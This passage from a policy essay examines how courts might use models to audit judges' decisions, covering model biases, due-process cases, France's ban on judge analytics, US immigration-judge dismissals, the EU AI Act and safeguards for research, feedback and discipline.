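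These colonoscopy studies are weak evidence about judges, who rarely find out whether a decision was right. A court could measure judges' skill using the same cases it has them decide unaided for retraining the model. If those decisions get worse over the years, the judges may be losing skill, and regular practice with feedback on outcomes would be a sensible response.

### Biases of the correcting model

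A model meant to correct human bias can have biases of its own. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice, a score or a set of probabilities for other software to use. A company could easily build Jev into a tool that checks judges' rulings, though it isn't the kind of decision model that predicts them. The team collected 41,500 responses in September and October 2026.

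Many of the results were good. Jev was right in all 4,500 attempts at nine puzzles with tempting wrong answers. When asked what price to offer a car buyer, it gave nearly the same answer whatever the buyer's ethnicity or gender. The only difference between ethnic groups that was clearly more than chance was $12.30 in favour of Black buyers, on a scale spanning $2,145. However, all the buyers were bank employees from a wealthy neighbourhood, so the test can't rule out bias in other settings.

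Jev did less well at ignoring irrelevant numbers. The researchers described a shoplifting case and added the total from a roll of two dice. The average implied sentence was 6.34 months when the total was 2 and 6.81 months when it was 12, a difference of about two weeks. In an earlier experiment with legal professionals, raising the dice total from 3 to 9 added about two and a half months to the sentence. The same change added only 0.3 months to Jev's, so Jev showed a much weaker form of the same bias.

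Jev made worse mistakes in probability. A person can't be more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have that job. Jev got a famous version of this problem right 500 times out of 500, so a supplier that tested it only on that version would have reported a perfect score. It got an adapted version wrong all 500 times, with average confidence above 94%. In 15,000 further responses to 30 new versions, it was wrong 54% of the time.

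The order of the answers mattered too. In one task, Jev had to choose between eliminating a small risk and reducing harm by a larger amount overall. It chose the larger reduction 99.6% of the time when that option came second, but only 65.6% when it came first. In another task, describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability Jev gave to the risky option by an average of 34 points, although its preferred answer rarely changed. If a court issues an alert whenever a probability passes a threshold, a shift like that could change whether it issues one.

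Newer or larger models aren't always less biased. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave language models classic psychology problems. On questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, larger and newer models were usually more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, compared with two for Gemini 1.0 Pro. On questions about preferences, such as choosing between gambles, larger and newer models tended to be less rational. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical irrational human answer to four of six questions, compared with one for the older Claude 2. Asking a model to think like a rational investor helped only modestly. All these models are old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

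If a court uses a language model, it should ask for a risk estimate and set its own threshold for detention, so that the model doesn't determine how much risk to accept. It should also test the estimates by submitting the same case several times with the answers in a different order, an irrelevant number added or the facts reworded. If the estimate changes, the model isn't reliable enough to correct a judge's decisions. The court should repeat these tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

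## What is owed to people who are judged by a model

Suppose a court's model shows that one judge jails low-risk defendants twice as often as her colleagues. The judge will want to know how the court worked this out and how she can challenge it. The defendants she jailed will want to know about the finding too, because some may have grounds for a new hearing. The public will want to know whether the court has a problem and what it is doing about it. The court can't fully satisfy all of them, because the judge has good reason to keep an uncertain finding private, while the defendants and the public have good reason to see it.

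### A score that nobody could check

In a well-known American case, the Houston school district used software from the company SAS to score teachers by how much their pupils' test results had improved compared with those of other pupils in Texas. A teacher could lose her job over a low score. SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score.

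In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that judging them by a model's scores denied them due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a public job. He found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district admitted that correcting one teacher's data would require rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's scores.

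The ruling was narrow. The judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use, and didn't order SAS to reveal its code. The district settled in October 2017, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers had no way to check them.

Still, the case shows what a judge or police officer with a bad score would need. She should hear about the score before anyone acts on it, get the reasons in writing, see the data and have someone independent recalculate the result. Her own cases aren't enough to recalculate it, because the score also depends on her colleagues' cases. Giving her those records would expose her colleagues and thousands of defendants, so an outside analyst bound by confidentiality could check the score instead.

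### What defendants can ask for

Suppose an audit finds that a judge jailed 200 people with a certain type of record, and that an accurate judge would have jailed about 140 of them. Nobody can say which 60 should have gone home, but the court could write to all 200 and offer a new hearing, before a different judge, to those still in jail. If it told only the people it was sure the judge had wronged, it would tell no one. Bail hearings are short, so even 200 of them are worth holding to release up to 60 people.

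American law gives defendants little help with this kind of evidence. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. The study found that, after adjusting for other facts, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but held by five votes to four that it didn't prove discrimination in his own case. A defendant who learns that judges in general are biased may therefore be unable to do anything about it.

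Defendants have had less success than the Houston teachers in challenging secret scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The score couldn't be the deciding factor, and judges had to receive written warnings about its limits. The two cases differ because the sentencing judge had other reasons for his decision, but it is odd that the teachers had more success when the defendant faced prison and they faced losing their jobs.

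Defendants' claims also conflict with private feedback. A confidential note might persuade a judge to change her habits, but a defence lawyer would want to read it. If lawyers can demand such notes, judges will probably oppose the programme, and the court may stop measuring anything. If they can't, the court may suspect that people are in jail because of a bias and not tell them. One compromise is to keep weak evidence private but decide in advance how strong the evidence must be before the court has to reopen cases.

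### The French ban

France has gone further than other countries to protect judges from this kind of analysis. In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning specialist, published an analysis of French asylum decisions. *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, Verfassungsblog, 2019) reports that some judges rejected almost every request while others rejected very few. Benesty also helped create SupraLegem, a website where anyone could compare judges' decisions.

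Langford and Madsen call the evidence of bias compelling because the samples were large and the courts distributed cases at random. Such evidence would show that the judges differed, but not which of them were wrong. Attributing decisions to individuals is also harder in France, where panels of judges decide many cases together and publish no dissents. The country's largest judges' union, the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), complains that such statistics can make the presiding judge of a criminal court look lenient or harsh even though the other members of the panel change at almost every hearing.

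In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, one of SupraLegem's two makers, who writes as pommedeterresautee, describes the site as a side project for finding tax rulings and says it was never meant to score judges. But when the government held hearings on publishing court decisions online, a union of administrative judges said that the site had ranked judges by their decisions on foreigners. Unions feared that judges would get labels such as "for" or "against" foreigners, that more litigants would ask for judges to be removed from cases, and that people would choose courts by judge. Another union opposed hiding judges' names, on the principle that judges shouldn't hide.

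*Amendement no 1425*, which members of the governing party proposed in November 2018 (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018), made it an offence to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The members wanted to prevent rankings showing, for example, that a judge is harsher than a colleague, or rules for women more often than for men. The second example is a simple test for sex bias, so the ban's effect on bias research is at least partly intentional.

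The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, upheld the ban on 21 March 2019, and it became law two days later. The Council accepted that profiling could lead to pressure on judges and to litigants choosing courts strategically.

Both dangers are real, but the ban isn't the only way to deal with them. Random assignment makes it much harder to choose a judge. French judges argued that statistics with their names attached pressured them to rule closer to the average, as deviation alerts seem to do in China. The union also reports that a parent at a school gate demanded that a judge justify an acquittal. But the parent knew the judge's name from the press, so banning statistics wouldn't have prevented this.

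The main argument against the ban is that it protects biased judges along with good ones. Langford and Madsen add that the ban is broad enough to cover ordinary legal scholarship, which often attributes a doctrine to a particular judge. The ban may also favour rich litigants. Artificial Lawyer's *France Bans Judge Analytics, 5 Years In Prison For Rule Breakers* notes that it was unclear whether a law firm could still analyse a judge for a client if it didn't publish the results.

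The ban also blocks most of the methods that researchers have used on bail judges. Contraction and Rambachan's test both require the analyst to know which cases went to the same judge. A code for each judge is enough, as in New York, but a French researcher would have to use the judges' names to assign the codes, which might already be an offence. The courts could solve this by releasing coded records themselves.

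It isn't clear how much the ban has achieved. In May 2025 the Union syndicale des magistrats told a government working group that most of the risks it had warned about had occurred despite the new offence, and that people could still spread such analyses on social media. It asked for judges' names to be removed from all published decisions, as in Luxembourg. The union didn't mention any prosecutions in its note. There may have been some, but the union thinks the ban is too weak, so it had good reason to discuss how well it was working.

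A report on the French government's site Vie publique proposes letting professional users see fuller versions of court decisions under agreements with the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases. A similar arrangement could let researchers study bias without making every judge's record public. This would require changing the ban, which currently has no exception for research.

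### Dismissals in the US immigration courts

The United States allows the publication of statistics on named judges' decisions, which France forbids. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) accompanies reports that name individual judges and give their asylum denial rates. *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* (Schuettler, 2025) found that one New York judge had granted asylum or other relief in 3.9% of cases since 2020 and another in 96.5%.

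Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and lack the job security of ordinary federal judges. In August 2025 the acting head of their courts issued *Adjudicator Independence and Impartiality* (Owen, 2025), a policy on judging them by results. She wrote that outcomes alone are not a proper measure of a judge's impartiality, but that a judge with statistically improbable results might be biased or ignoring the law. After accounting for the number and type of cases, the department could examine such a judge closely and possibly take action.

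Most of that is sensible on paper, but the department dismissed nearly 100 immigration judges in 2025, according to *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (Mathur and Bustillo, 2026). *Inside the Trump administration's unprecedented purge of immigration judges* (Alvarez) quotes a notice that cited the Attorney General's constitutional power to remove the judge and gave no cause.

The dismissed judges were mainly those who granted asylum more often than their colleagues. According to The New York Times' *Immigration judges are purged as Trump speeds deportations*, an April 2026 investigation, judges who lost their jobs had granted 46% of applications during the current administration. Those who stayed had granted 15%, and new appointees about 6%. Two federal employees told the newspaper that White House and Justice Department officials monitored judges' grant rates. The military lawyer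 Christopher Day had a far higher grant rate than any other temporary judge, and the department dismissed him within two months.

That doesn't prove that the judges were dismissed for their grant rates. The 46% and 15% come from courts with different kinds of cases. Comparisons within one city are fairer, and Schuettler found that the New York judges dismissed on 1 December 2025 had granted relief in 85.5% of cases, more than 20 points above the city's earlier average. But the department may have chosen which judges to dismiss based on their backgrounds. More than half of the dismissed judges had once represented immigrants. In New York, judges with that background granted asylum in 77.8% of cases on average, compared with 60.6% for former immigration prosecutors, so dismissing judges for their past work would also have removed many of those who granted asylum most often.

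The department told The New York Times that it was re-evaluating personnel to improve the system, but didn't explain how it chose whom to dismiss. A New York supervisor, who also lost her job, told Mathur and Bustillo that every dismissed judge she had overseen was meeting their obligations. The evidence strongly suggests that granting asylum often put a judge's job at risk, but not that the department based any particular dismissal on a statistic. If the department did make the adjustments described in its policy, the judges had no chance to check them.

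Even if a department followed the policy honestly, repeatedly dismissing outliers on one side would shift the average, which can turn judges who were safe into outliers. Suppose five judges with equal caseloads grant 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of applications, and the department, without examining any rulings, dismisses anyone at least 15 points above the average of 30%. It dismisses the judge at 50%, and the average falls to 25%. The judge at 40% is now 15 points above the average and is dismissed too, which lowers the average to 20%.

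The judges who remain have become much stricter. Among 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the financial years 2021 to 2026, TRAC found that three-quarters denied a larger share of applications in 2026 than in 2021, and the median increase was 28 percentage points. The New York Times adjusted for applicants' nationality, date of entry and detention, and still found that grant rates had fallen overall. New legal rules could explain part of the change, but fear of dismissal probably explains some of it too. Brea Burgie, a dismissed judge, told NOTUS that most of her colleagues would do what they needed to do to keep their jobs.

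The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the courts, doesn't accept disagreement with the merits of a decision as a valid complaint about a judge. This is a normal rule, since an applicant can appeal instead. But it means that an applicant who draws a judge with a 4% grant rate can't complain about the rate, even though improbable results can get a judge into trouble with her employer.

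These events support the French unions' fear that statistics can put pressure on judges. But the pressure came from an employer that had its own records and could dismiss people without giving a reason. A ban on analysing published decisions wouldn't obviously stop that, and job security would protect judges better. Journalists also used the public figures to show which judges were losing their jobs, a comparison that could be a crime to publish in France.

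The courts are still deciding how much protection immigration judges have from dismissal. According to *Reported*, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline of the dismissals, the board that hears federal employees' appeals ruled in March 2026 that the Attorney General could remove immigration judges without cause. Schumacher (2026) reports in *Federal Appeals Court Grants Full Hearing to Fired Immigration Judges* that an appeals court agreed in June to hear a challenge by two fired judges.

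On 1 December 2026 a federal judge allowed a lawsuit to go ahead by Tania Nemer, the first immigration judge dismissed after the change of government. *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'* (Naham, 2026) reports that the judge rejected the government's claim that the Constitution exempts its dismissals of immigration judges from the laws on discrimination and free speech. Nemer's case concerns her sex, national origin and politics, so it may not settle whether a grant rate is a lawful reason for dismissal.

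### The EU's rules on evaluating workers and assisting courts

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools that evaluate workers' performance or help decide on promotion and dismissal, and tools that help courts research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Employers will have to tell workers before using such a tool on them. People significantly affected by a decision based on such a tool will be able to ask what part the tool played.

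Article 6(3) exempts some listed tools that don't pose a significant risk. A tool has to meet at least one of four conditions, which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes. Condition (c) covers tools meant to detect "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", provided they aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the example of checking afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual way of grading.

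An audit of last year's bail decisions could meet that condition. A deviation alert that appears before the judge signs her ruling probably couldn't, because it is meant to influence that ruling.

However, a listed tool that profiles people is always high-risk. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work. Scoring a named teacher's consistency seems to fit that definition. If it does, little would remain of the exemption that recital 53 illustrates with the example of a teacher. The rule and the exemption may be compatible if the tool flags single grades for a second look without building a record of the teacher. Modulos, a compliance company, reads the European Commission's draft guidelines similarly, saying that many support tools are not high-risk if they avoid profiling and evaluating individuals.

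Using an outcome model to estimate a defendant's risk of missing court is also profiling, so the exemption would not cover an audit that compares judges' decisions with risk scores, even if the audit never scores a judge.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) stress what the supplier intends a tool to be used for. The law firm Freshfields notes that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't by itself keep a tool out of the high-risk class. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules just by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision.

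None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the tools discussed here, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applies to systems already on the market when the duties begin, so a court that buys a new tool in 2028 shouldn't rely on it. Suppliers who claim the Article 6(3) exemption will still have to register their tools in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping that requirement, but the legislators kept it.

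### Who answers for a decision changed by an alert

To avoid a deviation alert, a judge might impose 29 months instead of the 24 she thinks right. The extra five months come partly from a company's prediction and a threshold that a court administrator chose, but only the judge's name is on the judgment. A defendant who appeals sees her stated reasons and has no way to challenge the prediction or the threshold.

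The judge is still responsible for the sentence, because she could have imposed 24 months and explained why. The court's leaders should answer for the threshold and for how they treat judges who cross it. The supplier should answer for faults that reasonable testing would have found, such as a prediction that changes with the order of the answers. To stop them from blaming one another, the court could name one official to answer for the whole tool.

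The defendant also needs a record of how the decision was made. The court could store the judge's decision before the alert, the alert, her final decision and her reason for any change, and give all of it to the defence. But the record would also show her superiors each time she did not follow an alert. The court should therefore keep it for appeals and for testing the tool, and forbid anyone from using it to discipline judges.

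European data protection law supports considering what determined a decision as well as who signed it. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Different data protection rules apply to criminal cases, so the ruling doesn't settle how bail or sentencing should be treated. But its reasoning would fit a court whose judges almost always defer to a model's alerts.

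Supervisors can exert this kind of pressure without software. One current immigration judge told The New York Times that judges had to inform a supervisor every time they granted bond, and another official said that the chief immigration judge received daily reports on bond rulings. If judges have to report releases but not detentions, the rule works like an alert that flags only lenient decisions. Such a rule can influence rulings even if, as Owen had written, no official could direct a judge to rule a particular way. A court that uses alerts should therefore make them equally sensitive to unusually harsh and unusually lenient decisions.

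### Imitating a named person

A model trained on one judge's rulings can be used for more than measuring her decisions. Lawyers could rehearse their arguments on it, or a court could keep using it after she retires. In *Mimetic Models* (2022), McIlroy-Young and colleagues, whose group had built the chess model Maia, discuss the ethics of models that simulate how a specific person would act in new situations. They consider the effects on the person imitated, whoever runs the model and the people who interact with it.

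Requiring a judge's consent before anyone could study her rulings would let the most biased judges veto the research. Her rulings are public acts, and other people bear the consequences. But a court should get her agreement before it uses a model in her name. People may attribute opinions to her that she doesn't hold if the model is inaccurate, and if it is accurate, her opponents can search it for weaknesses or her employer can use it to replace her. The predicted judge in New York didn't raise this problem because it imitated judges in general.

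Private employees have a stronger claim, because their work usually isn't public and they may not have known that anyone would use records of it to model their decisions. A hospital that wants to keep using a model of its best radiologist after she leaves should have asked her permission while she worked there, and perhaps paid her.

Removing names gives people only partial protection. In 2021 McIlroy-Young and colleagues reported that a neural network could pick out a chess player from thousands of candidates with 98% accuracy, given 100 of the player's games. Judges should be harder to recognise from bail decisions alone, because a hundred cases contain only a hundred decisions, most of them a choice between release and jail, while a hundred chess games contain thousands of moves.

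If a court shares records that include the date and courtroom of each case, anyone with its rota could identify the judge. But researchers need to know which cases came from the same shift so that they can compare judges fairly. The court can replace judges' names with codes, and dates and courtrooms with a code for each shift. This makes judges harder to identify and still allows the comparison. The court should also make researchers promise not to identify anyone, since a famous case could reveal the judge who heard it.

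### Different safeguards for research, feedback and discipline

The protection a judge needs depends mostly on what can happen to her as a result of the score.

| | Research | Private feedback | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows which judge it is | Only the staff who hold the key to the codes | The judge and the person who prepares the feedback | The judge, her representative and the disciplinary body |
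| What the score may lead to | Findings about judges as a group | A second look at her own files | An inquiry into particular cases |
| Strength of evidence | Enough for the group as a whole | Moderate, with the uncertainty shown | High, with a strict limit on false flags and a human review of the cases |
| What the judge receives | General notice of the study | Her cases, the method and a chance to correct the data | Written reasons, an independent recalculation, a hearing and an appeal |
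| What defendants receive | Published results | New hearings if the evidence passes a level fixed in advance | Notice and a review of the cases affected |

In disciplinary matters, a score should only be a reason to open an inquiry. The reviewers should then check whether the judge ignored the law or the evidence in particular cases. They should also review some of her cases that the model didn't flag, so that they can't guess what the court expects them to find.

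The hardest safeguard to maintain is the separation between the three uses. A judge may agree to private feedback under one court president, and the next may want to use it to remove her. A promise in a policy memo wouldn't protect her, since the new president could withdraw it. The law could forbid the use of feedback scores in discipline, and the court could delete the scores after a year. An outside body, such as a university, could hold the key that links codes to judges.

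The public needs to know how the court uses the scores, but it doesn't need to see a noisy score for every judge. The court could publish how much its judges differ, how many of them it investigated, whether those judges were harsher or more lenient than their colleagues, and what happened to them. The public could then see if the court was investigating only judges who release too many people.
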